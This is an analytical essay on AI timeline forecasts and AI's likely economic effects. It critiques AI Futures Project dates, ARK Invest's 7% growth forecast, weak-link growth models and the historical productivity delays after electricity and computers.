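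The first argument shows that growth must speed up eventually if such an AI is possible, but not when. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. METR's January tasks go up to only 30 hours, which is too short to test this.

titotal's work also led to the discovery of a programming error. Halfway to a superhuman coder, AI was supposed to make progress in AI methods 1.87 times as fast, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Correcting this moved the median back by about nine months. With other changes, many of them prompted by another critic, Lifland's median on the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

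titotal objected to people basing life decisions on such a model. The AI Futures Project replied that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of publishing the model, but a correction of more than two years shows how little confidence its original date deserved.

### How the forecast has fared

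AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Prediction | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

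METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the AI Futures Project originally published, which contained an error.

The forecasters graded their own work, and their choices affected the result. Averaging all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but the forecasters averaged by category because seven of the predictions concerned computing power. Their grade for how much AI speeds up research also compared one of their own estimates with another. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had overestimated the speedup in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The forecasters published their calculations, so other people can weight the predictions differently.

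In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. It no longer counted some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores on which progress had been slow, so faster progress may not explain the whole increase.

### The forecasters' changing dates

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, then moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group had shortened its estimated doubling time and reduced the required horizon from three years to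 one.

By August the forecasters preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, because they could not agree on which time horizon an automated coder needs. They assume that the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 for an automated coder. The speedup minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the current speedup were only 1.2, this growth would take 33 months.

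They also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and got dates similar to those from speedups and time horizons. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choices.

Their forecasts then changed dramatically when METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast.

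In November all of them considered it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over the world's best researchers with no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

This is a large change to base on one company. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress only 1.24 times. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

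Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also now expects AI that can fully improve itself to become possible in 2027 rather than 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). He bases this partly on a test in which AI's judgement about experiments has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The best model beat the average of a small group of human experts, but the test has only eight tasks and doesn't cover choosing which problem to study.

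### Different dates for different events

Larger panels give much later dates, partly because they forecast different events. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from thousands of volunteers, has two questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The easier one requires a single system that can hold a convincing typed conversation, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The harder one requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assemble a model car, and score highly on coding problems and a wide range of exams.

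The Forecasting Research Institute set a more demanding standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions, when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Easier AGI question | August 2028 |
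| Metaculus | Harder AGI question | October 2032 |
| Institute's superforecasters | Better than 90% of professionals | 2047 |
| Institute's experts | Better than 90% of professionals | 2050 |

The Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its experts typically considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, their medians would be later.

Forecast dates can depend more on how a question is worded than on the event it describes. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They say the second event also requires employers to adopt the technology, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the two events are almost the same despite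 the 69-year gap between their medians.

The disagreement is only partly about definitions. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo expected about one year between full coding automation and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. Both therefore expect superintelligence, which is more demanding than the Institute's version of AGI, roughly two decades before the Institute's experts expect that AGI. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who work in the same organizations often draw very different conclusions from the same data.

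Even people who agree on the trend and the definition can disagree about what the measurements mean. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same doubling time for the same milestone, but the horizons they required for it differed 80-fold. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly points out that someone may expect test scores to rise quickly but still expect AGI late, because they doubt that the tests measure progress towards it. Evidence from real jobs might settle that disagreement, but another year of rising scores would not.

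### How accurate expert panels have been

Expert panels have underestimated some important advances. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The Institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

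Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, respondents predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. The same group underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The panels' errors are a good reason to doubt their late dates, but they don't show how many years to subtract. A panel can underestimate test scores and still be right that high scores are a poor guide to how well AI can do a job.

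### Reasoning from the difficulty of tasks

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do to some degree, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to automate mainly work that a programmer could spell out in rules. Deep learning soon made that view obsolete. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, made a table of AI's abilities that included neither programming nor mathematics.

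For new abilities, Erdil recommends asking what a task inherently requires, using the human brain as proof that the task is possible. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, or a total of 10²⁴ by the age of 30. AI developers already have that much computing power and, for most tasks, as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's.

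Evolution found such a method, and Erdil estimates from physical limits that its search used no more than 10⁴⁵ calculations. Developers have so far used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. He assumes the amount they need is equally likely to fall anywhere between their current total and 10⁴⁵ on a logarithmic scale. If their total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, they will cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives them a 16 to 20% chance of reaching the amount needed. Erdil halves the 20% figure because the model may be wrong, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

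He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse learning method with more computing power. His argument shows that AI may acquire abilities for which no useful trend exists yet, but the 10% figure is much less reliable. If the upper limit were 10⁴⁰ instead of 10⁴⁵, the chance before halving would be as high as 30%, and the data give no reason to prefer a uniform spread to some other shape. Erdil also extrapolates, since he assumes that developers' total computing power will keep growing rapidly until 2030.

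## ARK Invest's forecast of 7% growth

ARK Invest makes the most complete economic argument from exponential curves. Winton (2026) forecasts in *The Great Acceleration* that world output will be growing 7.3% a year after inflation by 2030, while the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 3.1%. Winton ends ARK Invest's video about the forecast by promoting the kind of funds the firm sells, telling viewers that "everybody needs to make sure that they are positively exposed to innovation".

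In the video he says growth will average more than 7% over the second half of the 2020s. Five years at 7.3% would make the world economy 42% larger, compared with 16% at 3.1%. The difference is about $31 trillion of output a year, roughly the output of the United States. The world economy has not averaged 7% growth over any five-year period since at least 1960. If it grew 3.1% in 2026, it would have to grow about 8.4% a year from 2027 through 2030 to average 7.3% over the five years.

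Winton also uses a chart on which world growth rises in steps over 100,000 years, from 0.037% a year to 0.14%, 0.3%, 0.6% and 3%. On this chart 7.3% looks like the next step. But the early figures are reconstructed from very little evidence, and nobody can predict the decade of the next step from a handful of steps over so long a period.

### From market value to output

ARK's earlier forecasts for deep learning were about share prices. In a 2017 white paper, it estimated that deep-learning companies could create $17 trillion of market value by 2036. In 2021 it raised the figure to $30 trillion by 2037. In 2023, Fortune reported, it forecast that the value of all disruptive innovation would grow 40% a year and reach $200 trillion by 2030.

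The $17 trillion forecast looks good so far. Nvidia was worth around $90 billion in mid-2017 and $5 trillion in October 2025, so its growth alone had supplied almost 30% of the total with 11 years to go. Nobody can say exactly how much of the value of Google or Microsoft comes from deep learning, but $17 trillion now seems more likely to be too low than too high. The $200 trillion forecast looks much worse. Winton estimates that the market value of innovation grew 20% a year between 2020 and 2025, and he now expects it to grow 35% a year until 2030.

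Even a correct forecast of market value is weak evidence of economic growth. A company's market value is what investors would pay for all its future profits. If they pay 20 times annual profit, $30 trillion of market value requires $1.5 trillion of profit a year, a little over 1% of world output. Some of that profit could also replace other companies' profits. Winton expects the value of companies outside his innovation category to shrink 4% a year.

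### ARK's record

ARK has made many forecasts for specific dates, and several of those dates have now passed. The Tesla prices below are not adjusted for later stock splits.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla shares reach $4,000 within five years | 2018 | Reached in January 2021 |
| Tesla shares at $3,000 in 2025, or $1,500 in a bad case | 2021 | About $1,350 at the end of 2025 |
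| Tesla sells 5 to 10 million cars in 2025 | 2021 | 1.6 million |
| 40 million electric cars sold worldwide in 2025 | 2021 | About 21 million, including plug-in hybrids |
| Bitcoin above $500,000 within five years, if institutions put 5% of their money into it | 2021 | Not reached |

ARK's first Tesla forecast came true, though most analysts thought it absurd when ARK made it. ARK also bought exposure to bitcoin in 2015, when a coin cost about $250, and wrote about deep learning as an investment years before ChatGPT. ARK's weakness has been timing. Its electric car forecast is the most relevant here because ARK based it on Wright's law. ARK expected cheaper batteries to raise sales 18-fold in five years, but sales rose about sevenfold. Batteries got much cheaper, but drivers did not switch as quickly as ARK had assumed.

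Being right about a technology did not always help ARK's investors either. Its flagship fund sold its last Nvidia shares in January 2023, before most of the rise in their price. In December 2021 Cathie Wood wrote that ARK's strategies could return 30 to 40% a year over the next five years. Four years later the flagship fund was still worth less than it had been then.

### Four routes to growth

Winton gives four ways in which a new technology raises output, and uses driverless taxis to illustrate them:

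- **More investment.** Companies replace the existing stock of cars.
- **Better returns on investment.** Each car covers eight times as many miles as a private one.
- **Unpaid work becomes paid.** People buy rides instead of driving themselves, which gross domestic product (GDP) doesn't count. Winton values unpaid driving in the United States at over $4 trillion a year.
- **Saved time.** Passengers can work, or watch Netflix, while the car drives.

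He expects the first route to add 1.9 percentage points a year to growth over the next decade. The other three routes would have to add about 2.3 points to account for the 4.2-point gap between his forecast and the IMF's.

All four effects are real, but raising growth through investment is hard because spending has to keep increasing. If companies spend $2 trillion on data centres this year and $2 trillion again next year, the second year's spending adds nothing to growth. To contribute 1.9 percentage points through spending alone, investment would have to rise by about $2.3 trillion every year, and by more if the builders drew workers and materials away from other projects. The data centres would also have to earn enough to justify each further increase.

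### A robot in every home

In Winton's example, an average American homeowner spends $2,600 a year on cleaners, electricians and other paid help, and the household does unpaid work worth another $65,000 at average wages. When he adds a humanoid robot, the household's contribution to GDP rises to about $62,000. He calls this a more than 30-fold increase, though his figures give 24-fold. The table subtracts the $2,600 that GDP already counts.

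| Part of the estimate | Added to GDP per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The robot, spread over five years | $20,000 | 34% |
| Extra paid work by the owners | $31,000 | 52% |
| Running costs for housework that nobody did before | $7,100 | 12% |
| Running costs in place of paid help ($3,600 − $2,600) | $1,000 | 2% |
| Total | $59,100 | 100% |

About a third of the total is therefore housework newly counted in GDP. The family used to clean the house for free and now pays $20,000 a year for a machine to do it. Building the robot is genuine production, and the family gains free time, but the house is no cleaner than before.

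Over half of the total depends on what people do with that time. ARK assumes they spend half of it on paid work. At around $37 an hour, earning $31,000 would take each household about 16 extra hours of work a week. If 80% of homeowners did this, total working hours in the United States would rise by roughly a fifth. About a third of American homeowners are over 65, and many of them have retired. Employers would also have to find work for everyone else at average wages while AI was taking over many existing jobs.

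ARK's $20,000 figure is also doubtful, because it is what ARK thinks a household would be willing to pay. GDP measures what people actually pay, and competition usually pushes prices towards the cost of production. The company 1X sells its home robot for $20,000, which is $4,000 a year over five years. If robots are that cheap, households will be better off than ARK assumes, but GDP will rise less.

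ARK counts 90 million owner-occupied homes, close to the official figure. At 80% adoption, 72 million households would each add $59,100 to GDP, or $4.3 trillion in total. That is 13.7% of American GDP, which is about $31 trillion, and spread over five years it would add 2.6 points to annual growth. Starting from 2 to 3%, growth would rise to about 5%, so Winton's claim of 5 to 6% roughly follows from his assumptions. The next table shows the results under different assumptions.

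| Assumptions | Total gain in GDP | Added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| ARK's: 80% adoption in five years | 13.7% | 2.6 points |
| No extra paid work | 6.5% | 1.3 points |
| No extra paid work, and robots at $4,000 a year | 2.8% | 0.6 points |
| ARK's, but 80% adoption takes 15 years | 13.7% | 0.9 points |
| ARK's, but only 20% adoption after five years | 3.4% | 0.7 points |

In every row the boost ends when adoption does. Once nearly every home has a robot, growth falls back unless another technology takes over.

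Adoption on this scale is a long way off. *Robotics* (Korus and TK, 2026), another part of ARK's *Big Ideas 2026*, puts worldwide sales of humanoid robots since 2020 at just over 2,000. Demand does exist. ARK Invest reports that 1X sold out its first-year run of 10,000 home robots in five days. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America projection that yearly shipments will rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grew at a constant rate over that period, about 90% a year, manufacturers would ship about 2.4 million robots over the five years, for factories and homes worldwide. If that growth continued and every robot went to an American home, the total would reach 72 million in early 2036.

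The robots also have to do the housework. Korus and TK forecast that Tesla's Optimus could match people at its tasks around 2028. They start from how Tesla's self-driving software improved with more computing power, then estimate how much harder a humanoid's job is than driving. They multiply eight ratios, such as 30 for one kind of movement and 16 for the variety of tasks, and divide by 100 because a household robot can be allowed more mistakes than a car. This makes a humanoid's job 200,000 times as complex as driving. They describe the ratios as conceptual. Doubling all eight would raise the result to 51 million.

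Winton doesn't expect heavy investment in humanoid robots until the 2030s, so his household example can't account for much of the 7% growth he forecasts for this decade. That growth has to come from data centres, software and driverless taxis.

### Low and high estimates from economists

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth differ by far more than the ARK and IMF forecasts do. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, published one of the lowest. He estimated that within ten years companies could profitably use AI for tasks making up about 4.6% of the economy, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

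His method is sound for small changes, but the 4.6% relied on early assessments of what language models could do, and the models can now do much more. Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach with different inputs and got 0.7 points a year. But a larger share of tasks would not be enough to support ARK's forecast, which requires world output in 2030 to be 22% above the IMF's path. If AI cut the cost of every task in the economy by 14.4%, the productivity gain by this method would be only 14.4%, before any extra investment. For ARK's forecast to hold, AI would have to make a large part of the economy several times more productive.

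At the other extreme, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or around 30% a year. Its main argument is that investment can quickly increase every major input to production except labor. A company can double its machines in a year, but without more workers, each extra machine adds less. If AI can do the workers' jobs, investment can increase labor too, and the additional AI workers can also do more research.

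A simplified version shows what this requires. If machines did all the work, output would be proportional to the stock of capital, and its growth rate would be

i / v − δ,

where i is the share of output that people invest, v is the value of capital needed per dollar of yearly output, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With 20% of output invested, $2.50 of capital per dollar of output and 5% wear, which are the starting values Jones and Tonetti use, growth is only 3%. For growth of 30%, v would have to fall to about $0.57. So full automation alone does not guarantee an explosion. The machines must also be cheap compared with what they produce, as an AI system that replaced a well-paid engineer for a few thousand dollars a year would be.

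Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they think high confidence is unwarranted. They leave open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would slow production.

Epoch AI built a similar feedback loop into its GATE model in 2025. In GATE, investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Under the default settings, growth soon rises far above any historical rate. But the model's investors spend many times more on AI than real ones do, because they can foresee the returns. Epoch AI offers GATE as a tool for exploring how assumptions affect the outcome, and does not present the default run as a forecast.

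### Weak links

The strongest economic argument against a rapid takeoff starts from simple arithmetic. Suppose a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest doesn't change. The whole then becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. If half of a ten-hour job becomes ten times faster, the job takes 5.5 hours, so the worker is only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time at all, the worker would be only twice as fast. This is the same arithmetic that limits the benefit of adding cores to a computer chip.

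An economy has more flexibility than a single job, because producers can sometimes use more of a cheap input and less of an expensive one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, the tasks need one another, and a shortage of one limits the value of having more of the rest. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". They show that if machines become infinitely productive at tasks with a share s of total costs, output rises by a factor of

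(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

When σ is one half, this matches the simple formula with an infinite k. Jones and Tonetti themselves use 0.3.

| Share s | 10 times faster, σ = 0.5 | Infinitely fast, σ = 0.5 | Infinitely fast, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software today) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 7.2 |

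With σ at 0.3, infinitely productive AI in every desk job in the United States would raise output by less than a fifth. The gain is this small partly because Jones and Tonetti hold the rest of the economy fixed, so the displaced workers contribute nothing. If all of them moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by nearly 80%. That is an upper limit, because a displaced accountant would not immediately be a good electrician. Still, retraining could matter more than the formula implies.

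Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, with automation speeding up research as well as production. In one version, machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Annual growth in income per person then rises slowly from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and simulated income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need a person.

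ARK's forecast of 7.3% growth is about 6.4% per person after subtracting population growth. So ARK expects output per person to grow slightly faster worldwide by 2030 than it does in the United States in Jones and Tonetti's extreme case. That case also starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, which the United States did not achieve.

The historical measurements behind both versions are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

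### If the weak links disappear

People who expect explosive growth reply that s will not stay at a third or a half. The last two rows of the table show why this matters. When automated work is ten times faster, raising automation from 50% to 90% almost triples the gain. With infinitely fast machines and σ at 0.5, raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the gain by ten. An AI that can learn any job could remove one bottleneck after another, including those that appear only after others are gone.

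Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, so it forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a formal version of the reply. In its model, production generates data that makes machines better at each task, and investment adds more machines. Output can become infinite in finite time even though the tasks depend on one another, and even if each extra piece of data helps much less than the last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

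However, it is easy to overstate how close s is to 1, because s is a share of costs, not tasks. When machines take over a task, it usually gets cheaper and its share of total costs shrinks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81% of tasks in 2023, but the owners of capital received only 42% of income, while workers earned the rest by doing the other 19% of tasks.

If 5% of tasks could never be automated, infinite productivity in the other 95% would make output only about 3.6 times as large, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people improved at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest these might include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A sufficiently good robot might do both, but parents and patients may not want it to. Jones (2026), in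 *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links could bring the dangers of AI sooner than the benefits, because an attacker has to break only one link while growth requires improving nearly all of them.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, another Nobel laureate, searched economic data for signs of explosive growth. He calculated that the cost of computing fell 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, but argued that this did not necessarily imply anything about the economy, because people also need food, energy and materials. Rapid progress in computing leads to explosive growth only if information can easily replace the other inputs to production. If it can't, computing becomes so cheap that further improvement hardly matters.

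Nordhaus first tested this on consumers. If people easily switch to whatever is getting cheaper, goods with rapidly falling prices should take up a growing share of their spending. He used American data on 89 categories since 1929 and found that the share of such goods tended to shrink instead. People buy vastly more computing than they used to, but they spend much of the money they save on other things.

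For production, he proposed six signs of an approaching singularity:

- capital easily replaces labour
- productivity growth speeds up
- a rising share of income goes to the owners of capital
- the stock of capital grows faster than output
- computers and software make up a rising share of capital
- official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity growth

Nordhaus published the final version in 2021 and concluded that the singularity was not near. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity*, an online discussion of the paper, counted five of the seven tests as failed and put the date implied by the other two more than a century away. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly interprets the results to mean that 20% growth is at least 100 years away. But these dates are extrapolated from slow trends in data that mostly predate capable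 AI, so the method would not predict an abrupt change caused by AI.

The tests are therefore worth repeating. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now repeats them every month for the United States. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six signs and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. One of the signs it drops is a rising ratio of capital to output. That ratio might fall in an AI-driven boom, as v does in the formula above. For each of its 12 indicators, the lab simulates what would probably have happened if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. A value in the top 5% of the simulated range counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one in the next 15% as mild evidence.

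| Evidence in July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; two measures of productivity growth; growth of energy use; two measures of capital's share within industries |

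If nothing had changed since 2010, about 0.6 of the 12 indicators would be strong and 1.8 mild by chance, so the actual counts of two strong and four mild are higher than expected. But several of the indicators overlap, and both strong ones were already rising long before ChatGPT. The lab deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. It sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

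The mild and strong results mostly show companies investing in computing, which is the first of ARK's four routes. Growth in output and productivity, which ARK forecasts, was still near its historical average.

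## Electrification, computers and the delay before output rises

Electricity took decades to raise output, so ordinary productivity growth in 2026 doesn't show that AI will have little effect on the economy. The economic historian Paul David (1990) traced the delay in an article on the dynamo and the computer. Edison and Swan invented their light bulbs around 1879, and the first central power stations followed within about three years. Yet David found that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. The factory share reached about a quarter in 1909, just over half in 1919 and about 80% in 1929.

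The large gains came in the last of those decades. Total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew about five percentage points a year faster in American manufacturing between 1919 and 1929 than in the decade before. Growth sped up in every major group of industries except transport equipment, which had already made exceptional progress in the 1910s as car makers adopted the assembly line.

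### Why factories had to be rebuilt

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Friction wasted power along the way, so owners packed the machines close to the engine, often on several floors. A machine's position depended more on the shaft than on the order of the work. The whole system had to turn even when only a few machines were in use, and a repair could stop every machine.

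The first owners to electrify often replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shaft and belts. Winton describes this stage in his 2019 paper for ARK and notes that dramatic gains came only in factories designed for electricity from the start, where each machine had its own motor. Managers could switch off one machine without stopping the rest, and could arrange the machines in the order of the work in a single-storey building with a light roof. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, emphasize that these factories saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

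Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrification. Their old factories still worked, and a new factory had to save enough money to justify scrapping the old one. Electricity from power companies also stayed fairly expensive until the years around the First World War. The industries that electrified early tended to be growing and putting up new buildings anyway. David calculated that the growth in electric motors could statistically account for about half of the productivity acceleration of the 1920s. Other changes also contributed, such as the fall in immigration and rise in wages after the war, which gave managers another reason to reorganize.

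### Computers and Solow's remark

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that it was still early. The microprocessor was about twenty years old in 1990, roughly as old as the light bulb had been in 1900, when an observer could have made the same complaint about dynamos. David cited an estimate that only a tenth of the world's businesses used computers. In a longer version of the essay, David (1989) warned that the comparison has many limitations if taken very literally.

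American productivity growth then sped up, with output per hour rising about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, roughly twice the rate of the previous two decades. The McKinsey Global Institute found in 2001 that six industries accounted for nearly all of the early acceleration. They included chipmaking, computer manufacturing, and retail and wholesale trade, where companies such as Walmart had reorganized their warehouses and ordering around information technology. The boom was short, and Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, points out that it is the only US productivity burst since the 1970s.

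Both surges were small compared with what ARK expects from AI. With computers, nine years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% left output per hour 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. Manufacturing was about a quarter of the American economy in the 1920s, so five extra points of growth there added a little over one point to growth in the whole economy. ARK's forecast requires growth in 2030 to be 4.2 points above the IMF's figure, about three times what either electricity or computers added at their peak.

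### ARK's seven-year delay

Winton's 2019 paper does include a delay. On his 35-year curve, the initial drag lasts about seven years, then the gains build for fourteen and fade over another fourteen. He calls the timing "intentionally rough", and it fits the internet quite well. If the internet's commercial life began in 1984, as he assumes, its gains would have built up from 1991 to 2005.

The curve fits electricity and computers much less well. Winton dates electricity to 1894, so its effect should have faded between 1915 and 1929, but that period includes the surge that he himself describes. He dates computers to 1965, so their gains should have finished building up in 1986, but in 1987 Solow wrote that they did not show up in the productivity statistics.

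For neural networks he counts the delay from 2012, the year of deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, so the drag should have ended in 2019. The table shows when AI's gains would begin with other delays, and with a count that starts in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Length of delay | Starting in 2012 | Starting in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| ARK's curve (7 years) | 2019 | 2029 |
| Computers (24 years, from the 1971 microprocessor to 1995) | 2036 | 2046 |
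| Electricity (about 40 years) | 2052 | 2062 |

Two historical cases are too few to establish a normal delay. The second delay was much shorter than the first, so a still shorter one for AI is plausible. But even a seven-year delay from ChatGPT's release would leave hardly any time for the growth ARK forecasts for the second half of the 2020s.

### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from the way statisticians measure output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A company that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign its work, train its staff and organize its data. These are investments, but national accounts mostly miss them because the company makes them for itself and never sells them.

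Suppose 100 employees each produce goods worth $100,000 a year, and their company assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Recorded output falls by 10% while hours stay the same, so recorded productivity also falls by 10%. If the redesign is worth the $1 million it cost, the company has lost nothing. Later the ten employees return to their old jobs, and the new way of working adds $300,000 a year. Recorded productivity is now 3% higher than at the start, but the statistics leave out the investment that produced the gain. Plotted over time, recorded productivity follows a J-shaped curve, dipping and then rising above its starting level.

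The error in recorded growth of total factor productivity is roughly

s_K × g_K − s_I × g_I.

Here s_I is unmeasured investment as a share of output, and g_I is the growth rate of that investment. The unmeasured capital it builds up earns a share s_K of income and grows at the rate g_K. In the early years, investment grows quickly from a small base. If it equals 5% of output and grows 30% a year, while the capital earns 3% of income and grows 10% a year, recorded growth is 1.2 percentage points too low. If investment later stops growing, and the capital earns 8% of income and grows 5% a year, recorded growth is 0.4 percentage points too high.

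Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that the level of American productivity in 2017 would be almost 16% above the official figure if it included the unmeasured investment that went with computers and software.

The J-curve makes today's figures hard to interpret because employees at first spend hours on something that doesn't yet produce anything, whether the investment will fail or pay off. The Harvard economist Jason Furman described both the dip and the recovery to the Chinese news outlet Yicai, in 冯's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026). He said that some companies have hired many people to work out how to use AI and have become less productive, that most have not really started, and that perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and are seeing large gains.

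### What AI has added to American productivity

Official productivity growth has improved. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% during the quarter, though single quarters vary a lot. The 3.6% figure will probably be revised up, since RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that the government has since raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%.

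Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. AI can't explain most of this improvement, because ChatGPT appeared only three years into the later period and few companies used it straight away. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly has older causes. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

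Furman guesses that AI has contributed about half a percentage point of the roughly 14% total growth since 2019. He expects it eventually to raise productivity growth from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. An extra percentage point a year would be about as much as electricity added in the 1920s.

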